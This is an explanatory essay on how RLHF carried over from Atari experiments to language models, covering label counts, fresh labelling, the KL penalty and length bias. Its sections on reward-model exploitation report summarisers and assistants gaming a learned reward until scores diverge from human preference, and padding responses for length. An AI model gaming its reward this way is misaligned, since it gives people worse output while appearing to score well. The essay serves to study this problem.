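Ziegler and colleagues began with an experiment much like the Atari ones. A language model continued passages from books, and a separate program, trained on Amazon reviews, scored how positive the result was. The experimenters hid this score from the model and used it to answer comparisons. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these synthetic labels, the model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the score. An Atari run used 5,500 labels, so this was roughly 4 to 11 times as many.

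They then asked people to choose the best of four continuations. After 5,000 such choices, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive text, and 86% when it was vivid description. For positive text, raters also preferred them 77% of the time to those of a model trained on the review program's score, so people's choices had taught the model something that the score did not capture.

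Summarising was harder to judge. After the model had trained on 60,000 human choices, raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own in 96% of comparisons. But the model was mostly copying whole sentences, and raters preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summaries by 55% to 45%. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is easy to check. Ibarz and colleagues had met a similar problem in 2018, when raters of Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring.

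Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this by training their raters and checking their work. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

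The team also tested whether the reward model, which had learned only from Reddit posts, generalized to summaries of news articles. It agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The Atari papers don't include a test on new material like this. The closest they come is the experiment with frozen reward models, which used the same games.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved from summaries to a wide range of requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Raters preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results come from people's judgments of text, so they would hold even if quirks of the games explained every Atari score.

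### Fresh labels on text

The evidence that raters must keep labelling during training is more mixed for text. Ziegler and colleagues compared models trained on labels collected throughout training with models trained on the same number of labels for the original model's output. The table shows how often raters preferred each.

| Task | Choices by raters | Labels throughout | Labels from original model |
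|---|---|---|---|
| Positive text | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Fresh labels made no clear difference to style but seemed to help with summaries. (The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for Reddit.) Each figure for summaries comes from 1,024 articles, so the standard error from the choice of articles is only

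$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{1024}} = 0.015,$$

or 1.5 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is variation between training runs. Ziegler and colleagues warn that this could account for much of the difference they found on an automatic measure of summary quality, because repeating runs with human raters was too expensive.

Bai and colleagues ran a more careful test with a model of 52 billion parameters. They trained one version using about 44,000 comparisons of an early model's answers. They trained another, with otherwise identical settings, using the same number of comparisons split equally among answers from the early model, a version that picked the best of several answers, and models already trained with RLHF. Raters clearly preferred the second version.

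This is good evidence that comparisons of better answers are worth collecting, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of fresh labels. A third of the second set came from picking the best of several answers rather than from RLHF. The later labels may also have been more accurate, because Bai and colleagues expect their raters improved over the project.

None of the three teams that worked on summaries or general assistance settled on the continuous labelling used in 2017. Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to debug and to monitor for bad raters, and recommended collecting labels in batches, which Stiennon and colleagues did. Bai and colleagues retrained their models about once a week on all the comparisons collected so far. So later work supports the idea that new labels should be collected as the system changes, but not the schedule used in Atari.

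### Exploiting the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues later tested reward hacking on text by training a series of summarisers against one frozen reward model, letting some move much further than others from the original language model. The summaries improved when the summariser moved a little, but with larger moves raters liked them less even as the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The frozen reward models from 2018 had failed in the same way, though that failure was measured by game score rather than by human judges.

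To control how far a model can move, both summarisation teams added a penalty to its reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a response 1,000 times as likely, the penalty is $\beta \ln 1000 \approx 6.9\beta$. For Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.03, so the penalty is 0.21. They had scaled the reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's output, so this penalty is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

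The Atari agents of 2017 had no similar penalty because they started as untrained networks, with no good behaviour to stay close to. Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work on music and dialogue.

Bai and colleagues measured how much a language model exploited errors in its reward model, without collecting new human judgments. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against one of them. The two reward models agreed at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the one used in training began to give higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting its particular errors. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. They acknowledge that the test can miss errors shared by both reward models, so it gives only a lower bound on the exploitation.

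### Why the quirks matter less for text

Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. This determinism also holds when people use the finished model, so experimenters have no artificial predictability to remove. Applying sticky actions to text, by making the model sometimes repeat its last word at random, would only make the writing worse.

Memorising a response is also much less useful for a language model than for an Atari agent. An Atari agent in 2017 met at most 31 openings per game, while Bai and colleagues trained on 137,000 prompts from their comparisons and another 369,000 written by a language model. No single answer could suit all of these prompts, but stock phrases can still do well across many of them. They found that some early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

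The score display has no direct equivalent, because a prompt and a response do not include a running total of the reward.

Endings matter less because of when the reward arrives. If a reward model predicts the same positive number $c$ for everything, an Atari agent gains by surviving. A language model receives $c$ only once, when the response is complete, and Stiennon and colleagues used a discount factor of 1, so later rewards count in full. A response of $n$ tokens therefore earns

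$$c \quad \text{instead of} \quad nc,$$

whatever its length. The constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined adds the same amount to every response and can't affect which is best. The penalty for moving away from the original model does build up token by token, but on average that makes long responses more expensive.

Experimenters still wrote some rules about endings by hand. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1, with no input from raters, to any continuation without a full stop in the right place and to any summary without a line break near the end. But such a rule only teaches a model where to stop, whereas avoiding the end of a game of Breakout takes most of the skill the game requires.

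### A preference for longer answers

In text tasks, the closest counterpart to a survival reward is a reward model that gives longer outputs higher scores. Raters often have good reason to prefer a longer summary, because it can cover more of a post. But a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself, and a language model can then increase its reward by continuing to write even when it has nothing useful to add.

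Stiennon and colleagues tested for this by asking raters to improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people, widening the gap from about 1 percentage point to 14.

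The trained models wrote longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about a third of their larger model's advantage over one trained only by imitation. After they corrected for length, people still preferred its summaries to the originals about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than before, so most of the result holds. But they made the correction after training, and a stricter test would train a new model using a reward model with no preference for length.

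The task also left little room for padding, because the team had selected posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. A model that answers open-ended questions can write far more. These figures come from a 2020 reward model much smaller than current language models, so the bias in current systems could be larger or smaller.

Length is a more troublesome cue than Atari's score display would have been, because a language model can write longer responses without writing better ones. If a reward model learns to favor length, raters who dislike padding can correct it by continuing to compare new responses, but raters who tend to choose the longer answer will reinforce the bias.

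### Recipe or false confidence?

One view is that the Atari papers supplied a method whose value later researchers established for themselves. The text experiments support this. Ziegler and colleagues retested synthetic, human and fresh labels before relying on them, and Bai and colleagues built an assistant without citing either Atari paper. Much of what made the method work on text also came from elsewhere. The language models had already learned to write from large amounts of text, so raters only had to steer an existing ability, whereas the 2017 Atari agents had to learn from scratch.

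The evidence was independent of Atari, but several of the same researchers worked on both projects. Success in Atari may well have encouraged them to try something more expensive, since such a project is easier to justify if the method has already worked somewhere. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of raters' time, and training their larger model with reinforcement learning took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

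The other view is that the Atari papers created more confidence than their data justified, which is a fair criticism of what they implied about cost. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they had the first evidence that such methods could be "economically scaled up" to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning systems. They added that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because labels already cost about as much as computing. That was true of an Atari run with five hours of rating, but it was a poor guide to labelling costs for summarising, although 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach a language model a style.

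Given the failures with frozen models, the criticism also applies to Leike and colleagues' use of the Atari results as evidence that agents need not exploit a learned reward. But they also wrote that success was not guaranteed, and a year later Ziegler and colleagues described the Atari work as simple. The researchers closest to the experiments seem to have been fairly cautious about them.

The first view better fits the evidence for RLHF as a whole, but the second is right about rater time and reward hacking. Neither problem had much to do with the emulator. Adding randomness to the games through sticky actions would not have shown how long it takes to judge text. A rater can compare two short clips of Pong in a few seconds, but has to read a whole post before judging a summary of it.
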